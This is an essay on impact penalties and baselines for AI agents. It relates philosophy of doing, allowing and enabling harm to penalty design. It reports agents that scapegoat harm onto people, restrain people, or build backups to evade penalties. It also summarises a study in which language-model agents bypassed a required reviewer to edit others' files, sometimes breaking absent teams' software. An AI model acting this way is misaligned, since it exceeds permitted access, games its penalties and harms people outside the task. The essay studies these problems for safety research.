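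McMahan also considers doctors who work in shifts. If one doctor connects a patient to life support and a colleague on the next shift disconnects her, the colleague lets the patient die, just as the first doctor would have, because both act in the same role. By this reasoning, a robot that takes the lever from the keeper also takes over the keeper's role. If the keeper would have allowed a flood by letting go, the robot would too.

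The robot may not meet all of McMahan's conditions for letting someone die, though. The victim must already have been at some risk regardless of what the agent might do, and the agent must not be responsible for that risk. The river was high before the robot came, but the town had a keeper, who left because the robot took over.

Even if the robot only allows the flood, it doesn't follow that its penalty should be zero. McMahan holds that a mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die rather than killing it, but few people would think better of her for that. Like the mother, the robot was being relied on, since the keeper went home trusting it to hold the gate. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan also found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself.

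### Whose protection is it?

McMahan wanted empirical criteria for killing and letting die, so that we could classify an act before judging it. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that he brings in a moral judgement anyway. On his account, help that requires no further action can still be in progress if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider". But what properly belongs to someone depends on their rights. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible.

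They also think McMahan's account has odd results. It implies that someone who empties an aquarium of fish they have bred lets the fish die. But if a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, it implies that the person would kill that fish and let the others die.

Ownership is a particular problem for the robot at the gate, which presumably owns nothing. If the town paid for both the gate and the robot, the protection belongs to the people it protects, and letting go looks more like what the violinist's enemy did. Fiona Woollard's account has a similar implication, because she thinks the absence of a barrier can be part of a harmful sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim. None of the baselines depends on who owns the gate.

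Persson and Savulescu's own account is much closer to the no-op. They say, roughly, that you let something happen if you knew you could prevent it and chose not to, and it would also have happened if you had been unable to make any decision. Someone in a shelter who stops feeding the fire lets themselves die of cold, while someone who walks out into the blizzard causes their own death. The no-op is similar to letting something happen because it has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step.

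Persson and Savulescu apply this to Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords allowed doctors to remove his feeding tube, which they considered letting him die. Persson and Savulescu reply that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have let him die. The stepwise baseline would make the same distinction, penalizing a nursing robot for removing the tube but not for leaving the bag empty.

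Yet Persson and Savulescu deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters morally. So their account fits the no-op best but doesn't give designers a moral reason to use it.

With the no-op as the baseline, the penalty for letting go of the lever can depend on the robot's hardware. If the robot's arm goes limp without power, doing nothing also releases the lever, so letting go incurs no penalty. If the arm has a brake that locks without power, doing nothing keeps the gate shut, so letting go incurs the full penalty of 100. The townspeople would probably not think that the choice of brake should determine how much their homes count.

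### Opening a gate that would have stayed shut

Suppose the gate has a latch, so nobody needs to hold it, and the robot lifts the latch. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, where someone removes a barrier that was holding back a threat. Foot's account, as Rickless develops it, treats them all as allowing harm. Quinn and Bennett treat them all as doing harm, while McMahan and Woollard treat some as doing harm and others as allowing it.

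Removing a barrier to harm seems to count as doing harm in some cases and allowing it in others. If a firefighter puts a net under someone jumping from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away, the enemy seems to be a killer. Jonathan Schaffer has noted that the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier, so if removing barriers only allowed harm, many shootings would only allow harm too. Withdrawing a respirator, however, seems to be a case of allowing harm.

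The stepwise baseline gives the answer that Quinn and Bennett would. The robot incurs 100 for lifting the latch, as it would for pumping the river into the streets. For a natural threat this seems about right, since the river will come through the open gate whatever anyone wants. (A threat from a person who has yet to decide what to do is different.)

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put removing a barrier in a third category, enabling harm. They think people should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. A designer could follow them by setting the penalty for lifting the latch at, say, 60. But the program would then have to determine whether a complete causal process connects the robot to the flood, which it can't do by comparing two outcomes.

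### Harm from keeping still

Jonathan Bennett's account doesn't need a no-op at all. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, distinguishes harm that happens "because he did" something from harm that happens "because he didn't". To tell them apart, we consider all the ways the person could have behaved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, the person's relevance to it is positive, which corresponds to doing. Otherwise it is negative, which corresponds to allowing. (Bennett originally wrote of "instrumentality", a word he calls poorly chosen in *Positive and Negative Relevance*.)

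Quinn tested this account with two cases about a man called Henry. In one, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. In the other, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Bennett answered with a case in which Agent finds himself sitting on Patient's chest. She will suffocate if he stays still, but any movement would let her breathe.

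| What the person does | Common judgement | Bennett's account | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still while the dust settles | Allowing | Doing | 0 |
| Moves and sets off the detector | Doing | Allowing | $\beta$ |
| Stays still on Patient's chest | Doing | Doing | 0 |

The no-op gives the expected answers in Henry's two cases, where Bennett's account does not. But the no-op fails when an agent is already sitting on a person's chest, as a heavy robot easily could be, because it gives no penalty for staying there. The initial inaction baseline gives no penalty either if the robot's run begins in that position. The never-deployed baseline gives the full penalty if the person suffocates, because without deployment the robot would not be on her chest.

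A designer could imitate Bennett by comparing each action with a random one instead of the no-op. This would give the robot a reason to get off the patient's chest, but it would not solve the problems of the winding road and the flood gate. Most movements of a steering wheel would take a car off a winding road, and most movements of the robot at the gate would release the lever, so on Bennett's account both the crash and the flood are cases of allowing harm.

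Bennett didn't think this should make the flood count for less. He suggested that allowing harm usually seems less bad than doing harm because harm we allow is usually harder to avoid, and that the two are equally wrong when they are equally hard to avoid. The robot's reward already accounts for the 2 points it gives up by staying at the gate, so on Bennett's view, reducing the penalty as well would count that difficulty twice.

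Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, starts from the difference between action and inaction instead. He looks at the person's most direct contribution to the harm, meaning the one that best explains it. If that contribution is an action, the person does harm, and if it is a failure to act, the person allows harm. Quinn also counts actions by objects that serve the person's purposes. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to save some people from drowning, and see someone tied to the track ahead. You choose not to stop the train because you want to arrive in time. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, since the train's action serves your purpose. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would only let the person die.

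On the winding road, the agent wants the car to keep moving forward. If the agent fails to turn and the car hits someone, Quinn's account suggests that the agent has done harm, even though the no-op would have had the same result.

Whether the robot does or allows the flood depends on why it lets go of the gate. A robot that leaves for a job elsewhere only allows the flood, because it would still earn its 12 points if the keeper came back and shut the gate. If the 12 points are instead for turning a waterwheel below the gate, the flood is the robot's doing, because it would lose its reward if the keeper shut the gate. A designer could tell these cases apart by simulating the same plan with someone else holding the gate shut and seeing whether the robot's reward falls. The inaction baselines give no penalty in either case.

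### Replacing the no-op

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the default on a winding road could be to follow the road, although they say it is hard to define such defaults without reference to a particular task. An agent that spills its coffee would then incur a penalty, because a car that stays in its lane doesn't spill it. But a car that only follows the road would still hit the pedestrian at the red light. The designer would have to add stopping for pedestrians to the default, which means deciding what a driver owes other people.

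Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe. This takes time and isn't always possible, and they regard it as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for continuous control. Experts would also have to decide whose safety comes first. The obvious policy at the gate is to keep it shut, but suppose that one night this would flood fifty houses upstream, while opening the gate would flood three downstream. With "keep it shut" as the default and a decrease-only measure, the robot would incur a penalty for flooding the three houses but none for letting the fifty flood, so it leaves the gate shut.

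A more flexible default is what a competent operator would do. A competent keeper would hold the gate, call for relief before leaving, and open the gate if that would save many more houses. The robot would incur the full penalty for walking away, but none for opening the gate when a competent keeper would. The designer would need to specify how long a shift should last and what risks a keeper may take. If a competent keeper would also pull a drowning child from the river, the robot would incur a penalty for leaving the child there. This default includes duties to help, which the inaction baselines leave out. It also describes what should happen, which Vika said a baseline was not meant to do.

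For jobs such as driving, the designer can at least borrow standards that already exist for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woollard's view that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that don't exist yet. Formal definitions of harm that compare an action with a default action leave the choice of default to whoever applies them.

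A less demanding default would be to stop safely. The car would pull over and park, and the robot at the gate would call the keeper and hold the lever until she arrived. The town stays dry in this baseline, so walking away from the gate scores −88, but the robot is not penalised for failing to rescue a child it had not been looking after. This default rests on the moral judgement that an agent may stop protecting people only if it leaves them as safe as they were when it took over. McMahan's swimmer meets that standard, because the man he leaves in the water was already drowning when the rescue began. The designer also has to decide how long the robot must keep holding the lever if the keeper doesn't answer.

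## A vase that a person then chooses to break: harm that the agent makes possible

A person who gets the chance to do damage can still decide not to, unlike the river behind the flood gate. In 2018 Alexander Turner described a case in which an agent pushes a vase to the left, bringing it within reach of someone who then decides to break it.

The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent for that decision. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would still be whole and out of reach, so the penalty is the same as if the agent had smashed the vase itself.

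### Leaving out the person's choice

Turner wanted a comparison that picks out only the effects the agent is responsible for. For each action in the agent's plan, the designer's program makes the stepwise comparison with inaction rollouts. An effect can count against the agent only if it occurs in the simulation that includes the action but not in the one without it.

By the time the person picks up the vase, it is within reach in both simulations. The person breaks it in both, and the agent loses nothing at that step. The push itself is harder to handle, because the program also has to look ahead from there. The result then depends on how the simulated person behaves:

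- If the person responds to what happens in each simulation, they break the vase only in the run with the push, and the agent pays for it.
- If the person acts in both runs as though they had seen the push, they reach for the vase in both but can get hold of it in only one. The agent still pays. Turner used this version for simpler settings and dropped it here for this reason.
- If the person acts in both runs as they would have without the push, they leave the vase alone in both, and the agent pays nothing.

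The program has to ignore the person's response to the agent's latest action in order to excuse the agent. It also has to distinguish people from the rest of the world. Turner assumed that it could identify everyone and predict them perfectly, because he wanted to see how the method would work under ideal conditions.

He added a condition that an effect counts only if it also happens in the end. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it has not broken anything, even though the vase would have smashed if the agent had stopped after the push. This condition would also help with the front door that lets in the wind, because the agent would lose 4 points for opening it only if the vase broke. The agent would then score 9.5 for closing the door and 6 for leaving it open. To apply this condition, the program has to know the agent's whole plan and its outcome.

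### Clinginess and scapegoating

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for clearing a table and loses 4 for each broken vase. It predicts that a person in the room will break the vase if it is within reach. The agent would lose half a point for the extra effort of putting the vase on a high shelf, and 2 points for the effort of holding the person back until they lose interest.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction | Turner's comparison |
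|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase within reach | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
| Puts the vase on the shelf | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Leaves it within reach and holds the person back | 8 | 8 |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent sensibly uses the shelf, but if there is no shelf, it holds the person back. Turner calls an agent clingy when it prevents other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. The agent that takes a diner's sushi under the starting-state baseline is clingy. Initial inaction penalizes the agent only for what people do differently because of it, but once the agent has spent a few months in an office, that could include most of what happens there.

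Under Turner's comparison, the agent leaves the vase within reach and is indifferent to what happens next. This is careless, but the agent gains nothing if the vase breaks. If its task went better with the vase gone, it would lose 4 points for breaking the vase and nothing if somebody else did, so it would have a reason to bring about its effects through other people. Turner calls this scapegoating. He concluded that a measure with this exemption is useless unless the agent cannot manipulate people. Some penalties also become weaker when an agent can create other agents.

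Turner thought there was a tradeoff between the two faults. Penalizing the agent for what other people do gives it a reason to control them, while excusing it gives it a reason to use them. Excusing the agent only when the other person acts freely would require distinguishing someone whom the agent forces to break a vase from someone who breaks it for their own reasons. Turner could not find a way to do this without first deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

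Krakovna replied that the clingy side might be less bad than it looked, since restraining people is a large effect. If the penalty for restraining someone is as large as the penalty for a broken vase, an agent that restrains the person scores 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 in the example, and it scores higher by leaving the person alone and letting the vase break. An agent with such a penalty might learn to avoid undue influence. Turner answered that he did not know how to count restraint as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive for offsetting.

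Krakovna saw a different trade-off, between the two inaction baselines. The stepwise version probably prevents offsetting, but as Turner set it up, it lets the agent cause effects through people. The initial inaction baseline removes the incentive to do this but can lead to offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the baselines would avoid both problems.

The mixture that made the agent close the front door does fairly well here too. Suppose the designer keeps Turner's comparison and adds a fifth of the initial inaction penalty. Leaving the vase within reach now scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, so the agent uses the shelf, which scores 9.5. Without a shelf, it leaves the person free, because holding them back scores only 8. The agent therefore takes precautions that lose it little reward. However, if it would gain more than 0.8 points from the breakage, it would still prefer that someone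 else broke the vase.

### Whether a free choice ends the agent's responsibility

Turner's first impression was that it does not. He listed several ways of contributing to a small forest fire, from lighting it in plain view, to persuading someone else to light it, to setting off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. We tend to feel less responsible further down the list. Turner suspected that this is because we are less sure of the results, and that an agent with complete knowledge would be solely responsible in every case. On this view, the agent should receive the full 4-point penalty if it knows that the person will break the vase. If there is only a 30 percent chance, the expected penalty should be 1.2 points.

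Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the distinction between making a harm certain and making it merely possible as separate from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In its example, someone adds small doses of poison to another person's meals. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed them, even though there was a 20 percent chance that the poison would fail.

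Common-law courts often treat a free, deliberate and informed act by an adult as breaking the chain of causation that leads back to someone else. There is a practical case for this rule. If shopkeepers had to answer for every foreseeable misuse of a kitchen knife, they could not sell knives, and they would have good reason to supervise their customers, which is the same clinginess that impact penalties can produce in AI agents.

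The rule depends heavily on the words "free" and "informed". If the person who breaks the vase is two years old, we would blame whoever put it within reach. Krakovna suggested that Turner's method should extend its treatment of people to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent. The designer then doesn't have to say what counts as a person, but the method also excuses an agent that leaves the vase next to a puppy.

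Philosophers who discuss enabling harm mostly have in mind the removal of barriers against threats that already exist, such as the latch on the flood gate. The vase does not fit that description well, since nothing threatened it until the agent moved it. Rickless, who normally counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, makes an exception for a hangman who opens a trapdoor under an innocent man. No threat to the man existed beforehand, so the hangman starts the sequence that kills him. By the same reasoning, the agent did not merely let an existing danger run its course. But the hangman's act leads to a death without any further decision, whereas the vase broke only because the person chose to break it.

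Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* describes two tests that help classify the vase case. The first is whether someone is relevant to the harm through something they did, and the second is whether an unbroken causal process runs from that action to the harm. Someone who does harm passes both tests, someone who allows harm passes neither, and someone who enables harm passes only the first. The agent moved the vase, but if the person's free decision to break it interrupts the causal process, the agent enabled the breakage. Barry and Øverland also apply this label to a rich country that knowingly sells arms to a dictatorship, and they regard this as a particularly bad way of contributing to harm. So on their view the dictator's choice doesn't absolve the seller, and the penalty for the vase should be between 0 and 4 points.

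### A survey about a runaway cart

Barry and colleagues also tested whether people without philosophical training recognize enabling as a separate category. They recruited 240 Americans online for each of three experiments. Every participant read one short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. There were four stories about another man, John:

- He pushes the cart.
- He fails to put a rock in its way.
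- He puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping.
- He takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.

In half of the eight versions, John knows that Tom will get hurt, and in the other half he has no way of knowing. Each version had 30 readers.

Participants in the first experiment chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". Those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". Those in the third rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

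| What John does | Chose "allowing" out of two labels | Chose "enabling" out of three | Should compensate Tom (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowing | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart, unaware | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Fails to stop it, knowing | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to stop it, unaware | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, knowing | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, unaware | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
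| Removes the rock, knowing | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, unaware | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

With two labels to choose from, people were divided over the stories in which John moves a rock. With three, their most common answer was "enabling". Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling harm is a separate category. The evidence is weaker for the story in which John knowingly removes the rock, where "enabling" received only one more answer than "doing". More than half of the participants also chose "enabling" when John pushes the cart unawares, which philosophers regard as a plain case of doing harm. Some may have chosen the word because it sounds less like an accusation.

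Rickless has argued that removing a barrier looks like doing harm mainly when the person who removes it is malicious. The answers partly fit this, since the share who said John allowed the harm by removing the rock rose from 37 to 80 percent when he didn't know about the cart. But ignorance also raised that share when he pushed the cart himself, so John's knowledge seems to affect whether people say he did or allowed harm in general.

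The compensation ratings for enabling harm depended on whether John knew what would happen. When he knew, participants thought he owed Tom about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. When he didn't know, they thought he owed about as little as if he had failed to stop the cart. To approximate this pattern, a designer could penalize the agent in full for breakages it predicts and very little for those it could not have predicted, rather than reduce the penalty for enabling by a fixed amount. The stepwise baseline does this if its rollouts let people react, but it also gives no penalty for unforeseen harm that the agent does directly, for which participants still gave an average rating of 4.87.

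In all of these stories the danger comes from a cart, so the experiments don't show how much people would excuse John if a third person's decision had hurt Tom. Participants judged who should pay afterwards, not what John should have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether the way people sort such cases can settle how philosophers ought to sort them.

### Language models that do each other favours

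An experiment from October 2026 does include a second party that makes its own choices, although both parties are AI agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents based on the same large language model to work in a shared codebase. Each agent had its own tasks and earned 10 points for every hidden test its work passed. They had no shared reward, and nobody told them to help each other.

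Each agent could edit only its own files, and any change to another's file was supposed to go through a reviewer. In every task, one agent (the requester) needed a change to a file that belonged to the other (the owner). After two practice tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. The owner's permissions still allowed it to make the change without review, and Choudhury and colleagues call such a change a favour.

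Other teams also relied on some of the files but had no agent present to object. In about half of the tasks, called trap tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, while a more careful change would help the requester without hurting anyone. For example, the requester might need pages of up to 1,000 items when the shared limit was 100. Raising the limit would change it for every team, so the more careful change is to add a separate setting for the requester.

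The requester is like the agent that puts the vase within reach. It makes known that it needs the change, and the owner then decides whether to make it. Across four models, the owner did at least one favour in 58.8 percent of the runs, and 43.7 percent of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the careful change, and at most 1.4 percent of its favours on trap tasks caused harm. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figure was 75.2 percent when its practice tasks had contained no traps.

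In just over half of the favours, the requester had never asked the owner, but had written to the reviewer, as the rules required, in a channel that the owner could also read. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send such requests only to the reviewer, one model still did favours in 61 percent of tasks, down from 86 percent, and the share that caused harm hardly changed. When they told agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed, the favours stopped, but the requesters also stopped making progress because the reviewer still did not reply. Restricting the agent that makes the change worked much better than restricting the one that prompts it.

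The next experiment tested a penalty on harm, using GPT-6 Luna and 200 trap tasks. After each task, automatic tests checked the absent teams' software, and everyone in the channel lost 10 points for each failed test. The owner lost points for damage it did, and the requester lost the same number for damage it had only made possible. Under Turner's comparison, the requester would not have been penalised. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, while the favour rate fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

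| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Requester's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 70.5% |
| Report on failed tests, no penalty | 165 | 42 | 83.0% |
| Report naming the exact cause, no penalty | 174 | 36 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly because the favours became safer. The drop in the favour rate alone would have left about 62 harmful ones. In some of the examples that Choudhury and colleagues print, the requester changed what it asked for. With the penalty in place, it proposed a separate page limit, where the owner had previously raised everyone's. A designer would hope for this result from penalizing the agent that enables the harm. The penalty also discouraged some harmless help. In one task, the owner had earlier made a safe change for the requester. Under the penalty, it approved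 the same proposal but left the edit to the reviewer, who never replied.

Since the penalty always applied to both agents, the experiment can't separate the effect of penalizing the requester from that of penalizing the owner. The penalty also came with a record of past failures, so the effect of losing points can't be separated from the effect of learning that something had broken. Reports without any penalty reduced harm nearly as much, and the requesters finished more of their tasks. The agents may therefore have caused much of the damage because they did not know about the absent teams' needs.

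This penalty also needed far more guidance than the ones Turner and Krakovna were discussing. Somebody had written tests for what each absent team required, and an agent lost points only for damage those tests could detect.

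## Two systems ready to do the same task: harm that would have happened anyway

An inaction baseline may penalize almost nobody when two systems stand ready to do the same task. When one agent makes a harm possible and another then causes it, the baseline can at least penalize somebody, because the harm depended on what each of them did. Stuart Armstrong first noticed the problem with two ready systems, and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded it in *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In this problem, two AI systems divide a task between them, and each takes over the whole task if the other stops. Each can then predict that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things, so it counts its own impact as close to zero.

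Suppose two robots are knocking down a wall, one from each end. A shelf of vases hangs on the wall and will fall when the wall does. Each robot earns 10 points for the finished job. The broken vases would add $D = 100$ points to a penalty with the initial inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure. A robot can prevent the breakage by taking the vases off the shelf first, but it loses 6 points if it does. If either robot stops work, there is a 95 percent chance that the other will finish knocking down the wall and break the vases.

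A robot working alone scores 10 − 100 = −90 if it leaves the vases on the shelf and 10 − 6 = 4 if it takes them down, so it takes them down. With a partner, the vases have a 95 percent chance of breaking in the baseline too, so leaving them on the shelf adds only

$$D - 0.95D = 0.05D = 5$$

points to the penalty. The robot now scores 5 by leaving the vases where they are, which beats 4. Its partner makes the same calculation and the vases break. Together the robots lose 0.1$D$, or 10 points, for 100 points' worth of damage.

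A higher penalty weight $D$ helps less as a takeover becomes more likely. With a 95 percent chance of a takeover, the robots take the vases down once $D$ is above 120. At 99 percent, $D$ has to be above 600, and if the takeover is certain, no value is high enough. Extra partners also weaken the penalty. With three robots, each 95 percent likely to step in independently of the others, each robot loses 0.0025$D$, or a quarter of a point when $D$ is 100.

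The stepwise baseline does no better. The rollouts predict that a robot's partner will probably finish knocking down the wall whether or not the robot strikes its next blow, so no blow adds to the penalty except the last, which adds 5 points.

An agent could also create this situation for itself. Arbital describes an agent that builds its own backup during one task. The backup adds no impact then, because the two systems together take the same steps the agent would have taken alone. In the next task, each system has the other as a backup, so it counts its own impact as minimal. A designer could penalize the agent in advance for this effect on later tasks, but an agent that tries to lower its impact across tasks could do so in other ways, such as influencing its programmers to give it less disruptive work.

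### Ignoring the other system

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Each robot would then compute its penalty as if its partner were switched off. Nobody else would then knock down the wall, so each robot faces the full 100-point penalty and takes the vases down.

Armstrong and Levinstein called this a patch for one particular issue. Another example in their paper, where they use the effect deliberately, shows why it is not a general solution. People need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each assumes that the other is off. A laser with only one correct coordinate would miss, so each AI counts its own output as low impact, and together they deflect the asteroid.

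The same reasoning can lead a robot to overlook a harm. If the wall were so heavy that only two robots could bring it down, a robot that ignored its partner would predict that the wall stays up and the vases stay whole, so its penalty would be zero. A follow-up post, *High impact from low impact continued*, describes another loophole. Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something dangerous if Bob is on. The danger would go unpenalized because her penalty covers only the case where Bob is off.

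### If I don't, someone else will

People sometimes excuse a harmful act by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. A driver whose employer wants chemicals tipped into a river may argue that a colleague will do it if the driver refuses. The driver is assuming that the river will be polluted either way, and that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been. The first assumption is often too pessimistic, since the colleague might refuse as well. Even if it is true, the conclusion is hard to accept, because the colleague can offer the same excuse, and then neither of them would be wrong to tip the chemicals.

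In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejected the second assumption. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the man worse off than he would have been anyway, so if we consider the acts one at a time, nobody has harmed him. Parfit thought this absurd and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. To exclude uninvolved people, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently.

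For the vases on the wall, the smallest group contains both robots. A designer can therefore use Parfit's principle to decide which robots to penalize, but not how much to penalize each one. There can also be more than one smallest group. When three robots push a wall that two could bring down, stopping any two would save the vases, so there are three smallest groups.

Unlike the driver, who controls only one lorry, a designer writes the penalty for both robots, and this decision determines whether the vases break.

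### Two sources of one harm

A harm can have a second source in several ways, which we can illustrate with a single vase:

- In overdetermination, two robots hit the vase at the same moment, each hard enough to break it.
- In pre-emption, one robot breaks the vase just before a second robot's arm sweeps through the place where it stood.
- With a mere backup, one robot breaks the vase while another stands by with orders to break it if the first does not.

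If any one of these robots had done nothing, the vase would still have been broken. An inaction baseline that looks only at the vase's final state therefore gives every robot a penalty of zero. Most people would say that both robots broke the vase in the first example and that only one did in each of the other two. Each robot at the wall has two of these roles, because it does part of the damage and is also the other's backup.

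### Dividing the penalty

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To divide a penalty, we imagine the robots joining the job one at a time, and note how much damage each one adds when it joins. A robot's share is the average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

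Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ robots, and $v(S)$ is the damage if only the robots in $S$ work. Suppose that either robot would certainly finish the wall alone. Then $v$ is 0 if neither works and $D$ if one or both do. Whichever robot joins first adds $D$, and the other adds nothing, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(D - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(D - D) = \tfrac{D}{2}.$$

The other robot's share is also $D/2$, and the two shares add up to the damage. If the job needs both robots, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $D$, so each share is again $D/2$.

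| How the designer computes each robot's penalty | Either robot can finish alone | The job needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with this robot doing nothing | 0 | $D$ |
| Ignore the other robot | $D$ | 0 |
| Shapley value | $D/2$ | $D/2$ |

With a share of 50 points, each robot prefers to take the vases down. But the shares shrink as the group grows. If seventeen robots work on the wall and any of them could finish it alone, each loses less than 6 points for the breakage, so none has a reason to give up 6 points to save the vases, although this would prevent 100 points' worth of damage.

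The Shapley value also requires a choice of baseline, because it doesn't specify what the absent agents do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that agents outside the group do whatever makes the harm least likely. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first car's failure to brake raises this chance to 0.6, or from 0.2 to 1 if the second car doesn't brake either. The average increase is 0.64, and the same calculation gives 0.24 for the second car. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

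The first car gets the larger share because it had more power to prevent the crash. Under this rule, a lone robot that lets a vase fall when it could certainly have caught it gets the whole penalty, just as if it had knocked the vase over, so the rule no longer distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. For teams of language models, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) instead replays the recorded conversation up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then continue with the same random seeds, and a baseline output, which can be a no-op, replaces the removed agent's output.

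Even with a baseline, the formula needs a value for every possible group. Two robots make four groups, and twenty make more than a million. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of agents behave, estimates the shares from a random sample of groups.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, avoid the Shapley value for this reason. They study robots that cause side effects only when they act together, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. For each robot, a central program compares the joint penalty with the lowest it could have been if that robot alone had acted differently, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. The program then scales the results so that the individual penalties add up to the joint one. Two robots that hit a vase at the same moment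 would each lose $D/2$.

However, the scaling gives every robot a minimum score, including those that could have made no difference. Suppose one robot breaks a vase, the worst possible side effect, while another is idle. The formula then assigns about two thirds of the penalty to the robot that broke the vase and one third to the idle one.

Equal division may not match ordinary judgements of blame either. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises the objection that agents who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame under the Shapley value. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) judged stories about an AI system made up of a language model and an agentic tool, and saw the tool as more of a cause of the harm than the model.

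### Holding other facts fixed

We can also ask which robot actually caused the harm. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a test for this, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use in its modified form. An event is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. If we hold some other facts fixed as they actually were and change the event, the outcome changes.
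3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

The second condition handles pre-emption. The second robot's arm never touched the vase. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the first robot's blow, the vase survives, so the first robot caused the breakage. The same reasoning works for a mere backup, which also never touched the vase. In the wall case, we hold fixed that each robot knocked down only its own end, and both robots count as causes.

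Beckers and colleagues give a military example. A drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to refugees or to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the camp, and the camp turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so an inaction baseline that compares only their deaths would give the drone no penalty. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, however, the bombing is the cause of their deaths.

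Overdetermination is harder. If two robots hit a vase at once and we hold one blow fixed, the vase breaks with or without the other. Neither blow passes Halpern's test alone, but the two together do, and Halpern counts each part of a joint cause as a cause. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, thinks this leads to mistakes. In his example, A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C, who shoots only if B decides not to, kills a prisoner. If A had not loaded the gun and B had decided to shoot, the prisoner would have lived. Halpern's test therefore counts A's loading the gun as part of the cause, even though nobody fired that gun. Beckers uses a stricter test that avoids this result.

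Beckers also asks what an agent must believe to be responsible. Suppose each member of a ten-person firing squad is sure that the others will shoot. If responsibility required raising the chance of the death, none of them would be responsible, which he finds unacceptable. He therefore says agents should first make the harm as unlikely as possible and then, if that leaves a choice, make it as unlikely as possible that they cause it. A squad member cannot make the death less likely but can still avoid causing it by refusing to shoot.

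The order matters because the aims can conflict. In another of Beckers's cases, an assassin can turn on a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode. If he leaves it off, a second assassin will set off the bomb with probability 0.6. Because of the wiring, the chance that the first assassin's choice causes the explosion is 0.6 if he leaves the switch off and 0.4 if he turns it on. An agent that cared only about not being the cause would turn it on, even though that makes the explosion certain.

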